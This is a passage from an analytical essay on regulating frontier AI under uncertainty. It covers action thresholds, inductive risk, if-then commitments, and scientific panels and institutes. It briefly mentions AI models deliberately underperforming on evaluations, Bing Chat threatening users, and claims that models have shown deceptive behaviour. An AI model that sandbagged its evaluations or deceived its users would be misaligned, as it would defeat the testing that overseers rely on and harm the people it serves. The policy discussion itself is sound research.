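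There are decent reasons for placing the burden on the state. The costs of a rule begin at once, governments sometimes abuse their powers, and most people think it worse to harm someone than to fail to protect her. But these reasons support only a limited presumption, which a large enough harm could outweigh. A person who dies in a preventable attack also loses her freedom. Defenders of the presumption have to say how much danger would overcome it.

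The same dispute comes up in arguments about AI timelines. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a reasonable person should allow at least a 1 percent chance of superintelligent AI within five years, and that such a risk already warrants precautions. One commenter replied that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, so the burden of proof lies with those who make them. Another didn't find the claim extraordinary, reasoning that a 25 percent chance of superintelligence over the next century, spread evenly, is 2.5 percent per decade, and that a fifth of that for the coming decade is still 0.5 percent. The commenters disagreed about the burden of proof largely because they started from different estimates.

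### How serious a mistake would be

Inductive risk is the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that no amount of evidence makes a scientific hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on the consequences of being wrong. She should want much more evidence to accept that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than to accept that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves that question.

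One objection is that scientists can report a probability without accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, and let elected politicians decide whether the probability is high enough to act on. Rudner replied that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted a hypothesis about what the probability is, and needed enough evidence for that as well. His reply is not fully convincing, since she can report a wide range or say that her estimate is tentative.

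Douglas (2000) gives a more practical answer in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*: scientists make many choices before they reach a probability, and politicians never hear about most of them. Her example is a study of whether dioxin, an industrial pollutant, causes liver cancer in rats. In three separate evaluations of the slides, pathologists had to decide whether borderline growths counted as cancer. Counting fewer of them made dioxin look safer.

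Scientists also disagreed about what the rat study meant. The rats on the lowest dose had no significant increase in cancer, which might mean that small doses are harmless. But with only 50 female rats at each dose, the experiment couldn't have detected an effect as small as one extra cancer per hundred rats. Countries that assumed a harmless dose allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that didn't. That assumption leaves the public underprotected if it's wrong, but rejecting it when it's right makes the rules needlessly strict. Douglas argues that scientists have to weigh these errors, because they choose between the interpretations and other people treat their conclusions as authoritative.

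People who test AI models make similar choices when they decide how many times to try, how hard to push the model, and whether a half-useful answer counts as dangerous. Suppose a model gives seriously dangerous help once in every thousand attempts. An evaluator who makes 50 attempts will see nothing wrong about 95 percent of the time (0.999^50 ≈ 0.95). If she then reports that she found no dangerous capability, she has already decided which error matters more, and anyone who checks only her conclusion will miss that decision.

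Douglas accepts that wanting a claim to be true is no reason to believe it, and the same applies to fearing that it is true. Inductive risk also doesn't always favour regulation. With a given test, an evaluator can miss fewer real dangers only by raising more false alarms, which also do harm. Reducing both errors requires a better test. Inductive risk gives legislators a reason to vary the standard of proof between rules, but they still need a way to set it for each one.

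### The action threshold

A simple calculation shows how probable a catastrophe must be for a rule to be worth its cost. Let p be the probability of the catastrophe without the rule, L the loss it would cause, C the cost of the rule, and r the share of the risk the rule removes.

Without the rule, the expected loss is pL. With the rule, society pays C and keeps the remaining risk, so the expected loss is C + p(1 − r)L. The rule is the better choice when

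C + p(1 − r)L < pL,

which simplifies to p > C/(rL). The action threshold is therefore p* = C/(rL).

To take invented figures, suppose a rule costs $1 billion, the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, and the rule removes 10 percent of the risk. The threshold probability is then $1 billion ÷ (0.1 × $1 trillion), or 1 percent. A legislator who thinks the catastrophe is more likely than that should vote for the rule, even if she thinks it almost certainly won't happen.

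She only needs to know whether the probability is above or below 1 percent. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, recommends a similar method, break-even analysis, when experts can give a range but no probabilities within it. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, a regulator can adopt it without knowing anything more. The method doesn't help when the range includes the break-even point, as it often does with AI. For example, expert estimates from 0.01 percent to 10 percent would fall on both sides of a 1 percent threshold.

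The share of the risk that the rule removes matters as much as the probability of the catastrophe, though people argue about it far less. If the other figures stay the same, the threshold changes as follows.

| Share of the risk removed (r) | Probability needed (p*) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 1% |
| 1% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 100% |
| Zero or less | No probability is high enough |

With these costs, the rule is worth having when p times r exceeds 0.1 percent. A legislator who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, but expects the rule to remove only half a percent of that chance, should vote against it. A colleague who thinks the chance is 1 percent, but expects the rule to remove a fifth of it, should vote in favour, even though he is much less worried about AI.

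If she is unsure about r, she can use its average. If the rule is equally likely to remove 10 percent of the risk or none of it, the average is 5 percent and the threshold is 2 percent. If it is equally likely to remove 10 percent or add 10 percent, the average is zero, and no probability of catastrophe would justify the rule. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI would probably increase existential risk therefore weakens the case for restrictions more than their doubts about extinction probabilities do.

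*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) gives some idea of how disputed r is. In January and February 2025, 24 US-based experts judged 11 kinds of legal and policy measure over three rounds. They weren't very optimistic that any of them would lead developers to reduce the chance of a catastrophe. They considered voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks the most promising, and mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions on who may act among the least. The panel was small, and its judgements combined desirability with feasibility, so a measure could do badly because Congress would never pass it. The results don't provide a value for r, but they are a good reason not to assume that a stricter rule removes more risk.

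The forum post's 1 percent is the probability that someone builds superintelligence, which is higher than the probability that someone builds it and a catastrophe follows. The post doesn't estimate what precautions would cost or achieve. One commenter objected that nobody can usefully research the safety of a technology that doesn't exist yet, which would mean that r is close to zero.

The formula is hard to apply to extinction because nobody agrees on a value for L. If L is $1 quadrillion, the threshold in the example falls to 0.001 percent, and a large enough L would justify almost any rule. This is the Pascalian reasoning that Narayanan and Kapoor fear. But a legislator who takes such tiny probabilities seriously must also consider the tiny probability that her rule makes extinction more likely, and she may have no idea which is larger. She also has to include in C the benefits that the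 rule prevents. If the rule delays an important medical treatment, C could far exceed the cost of compliance.

Farber (2022) warns in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* that ignoring catastrophic outcomes because nobody can quantify their probability may seriously skew an analysis. Leaving them out in effect assigns them a probability of zero, which is a more confident forecast than most forecasts of catastrophe.

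The formula also compares acting now only with never acting, although a government could wait and decide later. American regulators long worked under White House guidance that let them defer a decision until they had better data. The guidance also warned that delay has costs. Sunstein points out that regulators usually can't calculate those costs, because they lack the information they are waiting for. Waiting makes sense if good evidence is likely to arrive before the harm does and a rule adopted then would still work.

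### Evidence that nobody collects

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, doubt that good evidence will arrive by itself. They name Newsom's veto message among recent calls for evidence-based AI policy. They argue that postponing transparency rules for lack of evidence makes the evidence harder to get.

They think existing evidence is biased towards risks that are easy to study. Researchers can easily tell when a language model insults a group of people, and developers can train it to stop. The model may still associate the group with worse jobs or character traits, which is harder to detect. Effects on society are even harder to study, because nobody can reproduce a society in a laboratory. A government that acts only on strong evidence will therefore tend to deal with the most measurable risks, which may not be the most serious.

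The same bias affects risks without precedent. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it broke apart in 1986, and Casper and colleagues think this record contributed to engineers' neglect of safety warnings. The record was weak evidence of safety, because even a shuttle that failed on 28 percent of its flights would have about a 5 percent chance of nine successes in a row (0.72^9 ≈ 0.05). Several years without an AI catastrophe are also weak evidence of safety.

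Companies also decide what outsiders can see. In February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. According to Casper and colleagues, Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes, so other developers couldn't learn from them.

"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" cites tobacco and fossil fuels as precedents, because companies in both industries used calls for more research to delay regulation. It prints three quotations without names and asks the reader to guess which is about AI. One comes from a cancer doctor who testified to the US Congress about tobacco in 1965, another from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and the third from a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed California's SB 1047. The quotations are hard to tell apart, but someone who honestly lacked evidence would use much the same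 words as someone hiding it, so the resemblance can't show whether a speaker is sincere.

The tobacco analogy is strongest if someone is hiding evidence. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had already concluded from existing evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, but there may be no decisive evidence about an AI catastrophe to hide. AI companies also differ from tobacco companies in that some of them publicly predict that their own products will become dangerous. The analogy is a good argument for making companies disclose what they know, but a poor argument that what they know is alarming.

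Casper and colleagues quote a better precedent from the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway. Scientists predicted damage to the ozone layer before anyone had detected it, and the prediction gave people a reason to look for it. This precedent doesn't depend on anyone hiding anything, and it supports Casper and colleagues' main proposal that governments should begin with rules that produce evidence.

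They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they go about it. Banning a food ingredient is a substantive rule, while requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but think it is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner. They defend compute thresholds on the same grounds, since a company wrongly covered by a registration threshold only has to fill in some unnecessary forms.

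They propose 15 goals. One is for governments to set up institutes that study AI risks and evaluate systems. Nine concern documentation. Developers would register frontier systems, describe their intended uses and basic properties, assess their risks internally, commission an independent risk assessment, and publish plans for reducing the risks. They would also report on what happens after release, on security, on their computing resources, and on how they could shut a system down. Two more goals would help hold developers accountable by letting the public see redacted versions of these documents and letting courts compare them with those of competitors. The remaining three are labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers, and incident reports.

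Much of the list is paperwork because companies have a reason not to write risks down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a possible design fault may later help the other side in court. If every developer had to document risks, a company could no longer protect itself by staying ignorant.

They then checked which of the goals seven jurisdictions had met by February 2025. Their results come to the following totals.

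| Jurisdiction | Met in full | Met in part | Proposed only | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| United States | 1 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Brazil | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 |

The only goal that Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States had all met was having a government institute. No jurisdiction let courts compare developers' documents. The American figures predate SB 53. The totals also give a registration form the same weight as an independent risk assessment, which would produce far more evidence.

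Process rules still depend on a forecast, because information prevents harm only if somebody acts on it. So r depends on whether a regulator reads the reports, understands them and has the power to respond. Casper and colleagues consider the cost of registration practically negligible, which is fair, but an independent assessment of a frontier model takes skilled people and a lot of time. They reply that the leading developers have already promised to do such assessments, but that doesn't help smaller developers.

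A critic might also worry that process rules will lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if policymakers found the new information persuasive, which is how evidence-based policy should work. They are mostly right, but policymakers can misread information. For example, reported incidents will rise in the first years of any reporting duty because people have started reporting them, and a legislature could mistake the increase for growing danger.

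### Planning for the worst case

Tokson thinks governments can do more than collect evidence. He recommends maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome without regulation is extinction, and he supposes that the worst outcome with regulation is much milder. Under maximin, a government should therefore regulate even if it can't say how likely extinction is. He saw SB 1047 as a small step in this direction.

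Sunstein's 2024 paper takes an illustration from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. One option will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and the other will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, you should take the second. But if you learned that the first option had a one in ten million chance of getting you shot and the second would almost certainly get you slapped, you might reasonably change your mind. Maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case, ignores probabilities, so it is attractive only to someone who has no useful information about them.

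Rawls, who used maximin in his theory of justice, thought it made sense only when the chooser can't rely on any probabilities, cares little about gaining more than the safe option guarantees, and could hardly accept some of the outcomes the alternatives might bring. Gardiner builds a precautionary principle on these conditions and adds that the threat must be realistic.

AI plausibly satisfies maximin's conditions about unknown probabilities and unacceptable outcomes. Whether it also satisfies the condition that people care little about the gains they give up depends on the rule. A reporting duty costs society so little that hardly anyone would miss the money, but a long halt to AI development might deprive people of new medicines and substantial economic growth, which they do care about. Maximin therefore supports cheap rules much more strongly than expensive ones, and cheap rules already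 have a low action threshold. Sunstein's earlier essay *Maximin* (2020) likewise judges maximin generally bad for regulation but attractive in a few situations, such as when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis may recommend precautions in those situations anyway.

Gardiner's requirement that the threat be realistic also depends on a forecast, because someone has to judge that the threat's probability isn't negligible. Experts disagree about whether the probability of extinction from AI is negligible. Tokson relies on a survey in which, by his account, most AI experts gave extinction or something comparable at least a 10 percent chance. If that figure is good enough to use, he can put it into an ordinary calculation and doesn't need maximin.

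It is also unclear whether regulation has the better worst case. Strict rules in one country might move development to less careful companies elsewhere, one of which might build a system that kills everyone. If extinction is possible with or without the rules, both options have the same worst outcome, so maximin gives no reason to prefer either.

Sunstein makes this objection more generally against the precautionary principle. In its strong form, the principle requires a government to regulate an activity even if nobody can show that it is likely to do significant harm. He argues that this can't guide decisions, because regulation creates risks too. The principle would forbid a hospital to use an untested diagnostic system, and also forbid a regulator to keep the system from patients it might save. Sunstein thinks people miss this because they notice possible losses more than missed gains,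 and focus on how bad an outcome would be while forgetting how likely it is.

His objection does not refute weaker versions. The Rio Declaration of 1992 states only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Sunstein himself accepts that even a low risk may justify regulation. But someone has to work out which measures are cost-effective, which again requires estimates of C, r and L.

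### If-then commitments

Some rules let a government or company decide now and act later, once the danger is closer. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have certain protections in place if a model acquires a certain dangerous capability, and to delay the model if they aren't. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

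His main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The tripwire, his term for the capability that triggers the commitment, is the ability to guide a malicious person through making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He imagines someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise, who would have a better than 10 percent chance of success with the model's help. If a model can do this, the developer may release it only if determined users can't extract the advice, and must store its weights where terrorists are very unlikely to get them. A developer that can't meet these conditions shouldn't release or even keep the model.

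People who disagree about when or whether a capability will arrive can agree on the commitment because nobody has to forecast the date. Protections start soon if the capability arrives soon, and until it arrives, if it ever does, developers have to do little more than run tests.

Other forecasts remain, including that this capability is the one that leads to harm. If terrorists are held back by a lack of materials rather than advice, the developer will spend a lot on protections that achieve little. If the danger comes from something nobody has thought of, no tripwire will catch it. Karnofsky admits this, but notes that some protections, such as strong security for model weights, would help against many dangers, including unforeseen ones.

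The commitment also depends on tests that can recognise the capability. The ideal experiment would give novices the model and see whether they could build the weapon, but nobody can run it. Researchers could have novices do similar laboratory work with a harmless substitute, but this is slow and expensive. Most evaluators in 2024 used simple question-and-answer tests, which are much easier than making a weapon. A model that fails such a test probably can't help someone make a weapon, but evaluators learn little when a model passes. Now that OpenAI's o3 has outscored most expert virologists on one of these tests, they can no longer show that a model is safe, and evaluators have to run the expensive laboratory experiments.

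Because tests are imperfect, Karnofsky suggests a buffer, so that the protections apply when a model comes near the tripwire. The size of the buffer depends on a forecast of how fast capabilities will grow. If a developer tests its models after every fourfold increase in training computation, and the dangerous capability appears after only a twofold increase beyond the warning sign, a model could pass both the warning sign and the dangerous threshold between tests. The protections must also be ready in time, and in 2024 nobody knew how to make a model refuse harmful requests reliably.

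A commitment can also fail because people abandon it. Karnofsky suggests that voluntary commitments include an escape clause that lets a company stop complying if a less careful rival is close to building a more capable model. This is understandable, but it leaves the forecast about the rival to the company, which has an obvious interest in the result. Karnofsky thinks regulation will eventually have to replace voluntary promises, though in 2024 he considered it too early to write particular commitments into law.

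*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks what triggers someone might have chosen in 2020. It lists behaviour that looks deceptive or misaligned, claims that AI models have since done or nearly done everything on the list, and concludes that companies should pause. The post invents these triggers in hindsight, so no company broke a promise, and behaviour that "looks like" deception is too vague a trigger for a law. But a real trigger could also be dismissed once a model reaches it. People will know more by then than they did when they wrote it, and some will say that it was the wrong trigger all along. Sometimes they will be right, and outsiders will have trouble telling when.

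### Review and expiry clauses

A legislature can also pass a rule on weak evidence and arrange to reconsider it. A review clause requires someone to re-examine the rule by a set date, as California must do with its definitions each year. An expiry clause ends the rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it.

An expiry clause gives the legislature a chance to learn more and stop paying for a rule if it was wrong. It doesn't make the rule worthwhile at a lower level of risk. If the $1 billion rule above lasts ten years and its costs are spread evenly, a two-year version costs $200 million but has only two years in which to prevent harm, so the yearly risk needed to justify it is about the same.

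That gain depends on a forecast that useful evidence will appear before the deadline. Evidence about capabilities probably will, since models improve quickly and testers publish results, but evidence about whether the rule prevented a catastrophe probably won't. If legislators treat a few quiet years as proof that the rule was unnecessary, it may expire just as the danger arrives. A review clause carries the opposite risk, that an unnecessary rule will continue because the reviewers do nothing or have no power to change it.

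An expiry date suits a temporary limit on an action that nobody can undo, such as the open release of a particular model. The case for a one-year ban depends on a forecast that better tests or defences will be developed within the year.

### Declaring the assumptions

If-then commitments rest on many assumptions that developers rarely spell out. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, want regulators to require developers that rely on evaluations to publish these assumptions and justify them, except where publication would be dangerous. Outside experts would review the justifications, and development would have to stop if they found them inadequate or if the evaluations revealed an unacceptable danger.

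Barnett and Thiergart identify three main assumptions behind evaluations of an existing model. The first is that the evaluators have thought of every important way the model could cause harm. The second is that a model that fails their test tasks would also fail at the dangerous task. The third is that they have brought out the model's full abilities, which they won't have done if they used poor prompts or if the model deliberately underperformed.

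To predict whether future models will be dangerous, evaluators must make seven assumptions. Three resemble those for existing models: that they have foreseen the new dangers, that their tasks measure the warning signs, and that they have brought out the model's full ability on those tasks. They must also assume that the warning signs always come before the danger, and that they come early enough for someone to react. Finally, they must assume that they are tracking everything that makes models more capable, including better algorithms and data, and that they can use this information to forecast capabilities accurately. Barnett and Thiergart note that evaluators have no track record of such forecasts and may not get one, because dangerous systems may be only a few generations of models away.

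A published list of a forecast's assumptions would make the forecast much easier to check. A biologist could dispute the claim that a test task resembles real laboratory work without disputing the whole safety case. The list would also expose the sort of choice that Douglas found in the dioxin studies. But if a developer omitted an assumption or the reviewers wrongly accepted one, the list would give the public a false sense of security, and the review would add to it.

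Requiring development to stop is far more demanding than requiring publication. Barnett and Thiergart believe that developers may be able to justify many of the assumptions about misuse by people, but that nobody yet knows how to justify several of the assumptions about AI systems acting on their own. They also want development of high-risk systems to continue only if the assumptions hold with very high probability. A regulator who applied this strictly would have to halt frontier development as soon as the rule took effect. The rule would in practice place the burden of proof on developers, as the Wingspread declaration did, and the rule's supporters would have to show that the danger justifies a halt.

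A legislature could adopt the duty to publish without the automatic halt. This process rule would be inexpensive, but much would depend on the outside reviewers. Barnett and Thiergart call them third-party experts but don't say who would appoint or pay them, or how much of a company's evidence they could see.

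## Scientific panels and government institutes as checkers

A government could appoint and pay scientists to review the forecasts. They would answer to the public, at least in principle, and would lose no business if a company disliked their findings. By contrast, a company that reviews its own forecasts has a product to sell, and a private auditor could lose a client over an unwelcome report.

A public body can also give everyone the same account of the evidence. If each side in a legislature brings its own experts, members have to decide whose experts are right before they can discuss what to do, and few are equipped to do that. Countries without AI companies gain the most. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the United Nations set up to assess the evidence for all its members, wrote in its preliminary report that most governments, even in many advanced economies,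 lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. A joint assessment lets them use specialists they couldn't hire.

The drawback of a shared account is that every government relying on it also shares its mistakes. If thirty governments make their own forecasts, some will probably be roughly right. But if they all rely on one panel and it is wrong, nobody has a rival forecast that might reveal the error. So a panel has to be public and also forecast well, or be candid about where it can't.

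### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created a panel of 40 people who serve in their personal capacity for three years. At most two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN. One co-chair comes from a developed country and one from a developing country. The members synthesise existing research in an annual report and write shorter thematic briefs when they see a need. They may not cover military uses of AI, and their reports should be relevant to policy but not prescribe it.

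The panel had more than 2,600 candidates, according to António Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. Three UN bodies reviewed them, Guterres recommended 40, and the General Assembly voted on the list as a whole in February 2026. It approved the list 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

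Candidates had to disclose conflicts of interest, but the General Assembly didn't bar people from industry. One panel member, Joëlle Barral, is an executive at Google DeepMind (The Straits Times, *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*). In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, Ahmed (2026) alleged ties between the panel and funders of OpenAI and Anthropic.

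The members only synthesise research, so they don't test models or collect data. Of the four ways to check a forecast, they can judge its method and compare its author's past forecasts with what happened, but they can't inspect data that a company keeps private.

### What the panel did with forecasts

The panel first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July. It is most confident about present capabilities, for which it cites scores on published tests.

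The panel's list of future capabilities starts with larger models and early agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks by themselves, in the short term. In the medium term it expects networks of agents and AI that can reason about causes, and in the long term "self-organizing and self-improving agents" and an exponential acceleration of the technology. The list has no dates or probabilities, so nobody will be able to show that it was wrong. It also describes a single path, whereas Bengio stressed at the launch that there were many. According to the machine transcript published by the United Nations, he said that companies might hit a wall next month, that the present trend might continue, or that AI might speed up AI research, and that he didn't know which would happen. A legislator would have learned more about the uncertainty from his answer than from the list.

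The panel handled economic forecasts better, by printing several that conflict. At the low end, AI adds less than 1 percent to productivity over ten years. Other forecasters expect output to be 5 to 7 percent higher over the same period. In a scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold while wages fall sharply. The panel gives a reason for the disagreement in a footnote about a large survey of economists, AI researchers and others. Most of the respondents' disagreement remained even when they assumed the same rate of AI progress, because they disagreed about how labour markets would absorb AI.

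Bengio gave nearly the opposite explanation at the launch, saying that economists typically disagree because they have different expectations of where AI is going. The difference matters for policy because a better capability forecast would settle much of the economic dispute if he is right, but rather little of it if the survey is right.

The panel also lists subjects on which it can't yet draw confident conclusions, and frontier AI rules rest on assumptions about two of them. It finds that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make biological weapons, but that the extent of the danger is poorly understood. It also finds little evidence on whether existing rules and standards work. A legislator who wanted support for a law like SB 53 would therefore find a good account of what AI systems can do now. But the panel admits that it can't say much about the harm to expect or how much of it a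 law would prevent, so those parts of her case would rest on judgement.

### What a consensus rule leaves out

The members describe the report as a "broad consensus" and add that no member has to endorse every point. Ressa went further, calling it "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling" and the minimum on which all 40 agreed. She said the most contested findings had needed the most evidence and negotiation. The National also reported that the panel had been deliberately cautious.

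A consensus rule makes each finding more trustworthy, because people from very different backgrounds have accepted it. It works well for facts about the present but badly for probabilities, because a legislature weighing a risk needs the whole range of opinion, and a consensus gives it only one end of that range.

Suppose ten of the 40 members put the chance of some catastrophe at 10 percent, twenty put it at 1 percent, and ten put it at 0.1 percent. All of them could sign a statement that the chance is at least 0.1 percent, while the average of their estimates is about 3 percent (121 ÷ 40). If a rule is worth adopting whenever the chance exceeds 1 percent, as in the earlier example of an action threshold, the average would justify the rule but the agreed statement would not.

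Ressa's image of a floor is also one-sided. All 40 members could equally sign a statement that the chance is at most 10 percent, which a company could quote as reassurance. Requiring agreement removes the most optimistic claims as well as the most alarming ones. What remains may have little content, which was also the problem with Kappel's consensus test.

### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chairs an older assessment, the International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned at its 2023 summit on AI safety. It covers only general-purpose AI, and mainly its risks. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in early 2025 and the second in February 2026.

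The International AI Safety Report has not depended on agreement in the way the UN panel does. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) explains that the British government gave the chair full editorial control of the interim version. Representatives of 30 countries, the EU and the UN could comment and record dissent. The Irish representative objected that the tone was too negative, and the text stayed as it was, with the objection recorded beside it. A UN panel member with the same objection can negotiate over the passage itself. The chair's control keeps contested findings in, but readers have to trust one person's judgement about which findings to include.

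The two bodies also had to decide which research to believe. Much of the best work on frontier AI never goes through peer review, because the field moves too fast. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) reports that sources for the 2025 edition were chosen for their originality, their impact, and how open the researchers were about their methods and limitations. These criteria are sensible, but applying them takes judgement, and other experts might choose differently.

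In the 2026 edition, Bengio and his co-writers say that progress could plausibly slow down, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically before 2030. This represents the uncertainty more fairly than the UN panel's single path, but it can hardly turn out wrong, since one of the three is almost certain to happen. To make the forecast checkable, they would have to say how likely each outcome is.

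The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, uses a scale that assigns probabilities to words, so that "likely" means at least 66 percent. After enough statements, anyone can count how many of the outcomes it called likely happened. An AI panel could adopt the scale now for questions that resolve within a year or two. Its members would have to accept being visibly wrong some of the time, which is uncomfortable for a new body that depends on governments' goodwill.

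Agreement between the two assessments is weaker evidence than agreement between two groups that had worked separately. The same scientist chairs both, and the UN panel cites the 2026 edition of the other for several of its findings, including that assurance of safety largely depends on developers' goodwill.

### Institutes that can test models

Government institutes can run tests, which the panels can't. The best known is the UK AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The British government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. Its staff test frontier models, often before release, but only with the developers' agreement. No law requires a company to give them a model.

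The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops measurements and standards but does not regulate. It too began as an AI safety institute. When the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025, it told the centre to make voluntary agreements with developers and to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Because Congress didn't write this mandate, a new administration can change it quickly.

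The European Union has gone furthest in law. Under Article 68 of the AI Act, the European Commission selects a scientific panel of experts who must be independent of every AI provider. A 2025 regulation allows up to 60 members, and the Commission began recruiting that year. The panel can formally alert the Commission to a model that poses a concrete risk across the Union, and can ask it to demand information from a provider. The Commission may evaluate a model itself, appoint panel members to help, and require access to the model or its source code. Lawmakers set August 2026 as the date from which it could fine providers that refuse.

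The European experts have a legal route to a company's data, but only through the Commission, which can refuse their request. They are also the only one of the three groups whose findings can trigger legal duties, since an alert may lead the Commission to classify a model as posing systemic risk. The British and American testers may well see more in practice, because a company that has agreed to cooperate can explain its system and answer questions, whereas one complying with an order may hand over only what the order lists. But voluntary access is least reliable when testing matters most, because a developer has the most reason to withdraw when it expects bad results.

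All three bodies mainly deal with what a model can do now. None is responsible for checking whether a legislature's forecast of harm is sound, or whether a proposed law would reduce that harm.

### Rigour and representation

People disagreed about how to design a scientific panel on AI long before the UN's panel met. Governments want an assessment they can act on politically, while scientists want freedom from political influence. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, a former AI negotiator for a bloc of 134 developing countries, calls the balance between these aims fragile.

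Pouget and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, concluded that no single body could combine speed and bluntness with government support, so they proposed two reports. The UN would produce a broad report every few years. Governments would be deeply involved in drafting it, as they are at the IPCC, which would make it slow but commit them to its conclusions. Independent scientists would write a narrower, quicker and blunter report every year on the risks of advanced AI, hosted by another organization such as the OECD, the International Science Council or the network of AI safety institutes.

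Pouget and colleagues warned the UN against a purely technical process led by scientists, which they thought might dilute the discussion of risk without gaining the legitimacy that comes from involving states. The General Assembly then created something close to that. Its panel of scientists covers topics from farming to child safety, reports every year, and doesn't submit its text to governments for approval. The warning has proved partly right. The preliminary report covers the risks of advanced AI alongside seven broad fields of enquiry, and the country with most of the world's AI computing power voted against the panel, though 117 states voted for it. The International AI Safety Report has continued, so there are two reports, but both are led by scientists and neither has the state involvement that Pouget and colleagues wanted from the UN.

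In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed a single body meant to be both rigorous and representative. (Robert Trager, of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, worked on both proposals.) A committee of 15 to 20 experts without current ties to industry or government would write the annual report, and a council of 40 member states would then approve it. Any state could add a footnote of dissent, but changing the experts' words would require a two-thirds majority, or 27 of the 40.

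The footnote is the best part of this design because it lets a government object to a forecast without blocking it, and readers can see who objected. The two-thirds vote is riskier. It would stop one or two powerful states from vetoing a finding, but 27 governments could still change a probability to one that no scientist on the committee believed. Critics have accused the IPCC of making its predictions too optimistic for the sake of political compromise, even though its drafters have to persuade everyone rather than a two-thirds majority.

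Morse and colleagues also wanted the experts to represent every credible position on a question. For forecasts, this is a better rule than consensus. In the example of the 40 estimates, the report would give 0.1, 1 and 10 percent, with the reasoning behind each. Somebody would still have to decide which positions were credible, and a person who thinks the risk is negligible may find 10 percent as implausible as others find zero.

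Rishi Bommasani, first author of the California report that followed Newsom's veto, thinks the problem is instead that nobody was forming a scientific consensus about the evidence when he wrote, before the UN panel existed. Researchers already produced plenty of evidence, and he considers the International AI Safety Report the best example of synthesising it. He proposes that NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, work on forming a consensus. More than 16,000 people attended in 2024, far more than could sit on any panel, and AI researchers already respect the conference. He would borrow from the IPCC, whose authors argue until they reach reasoned agreement, don't vote, and report the disagreement when they fail.

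Broad participation would make the result harder to dismiss as the opinion of a few government appointees. Bommasani concedes that NeurIPS depends heavily on industry money and that companies have an interest in AI policy, but thinks conflict-of-interest rules like those the conference uses for peer review can manage this. That seems optimistic. A reviewer with a conflict can pass a paper to someone else, but when a whole field depends on the same few companies, there may be too few people without conflicts to judge the question.

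The more serious problem is that a NeurIPS consensus could strengthen the premises about capability but not those about harm or the effects of rules. Machine learning researchers are the right people to ask whether a test measures what its designers claim or whether a safeguard is technically feasible, but they have no special knowledge of how terrorists obtain materials or how companies respond to reporting duties.

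### A comparison with budget forecasts

Britain already has a public body that checks the forecasts behind government policy. George Osborne created the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) as Chancellor in 2010, in response to the suspicion that chancellors adjusted economic forecasts to suit their budgets. Parliament established it in law in 2011. Its economists forecast growth, tax revenue and borrowing, and examine the government's estimates of what each new tax or spending measure will cost.

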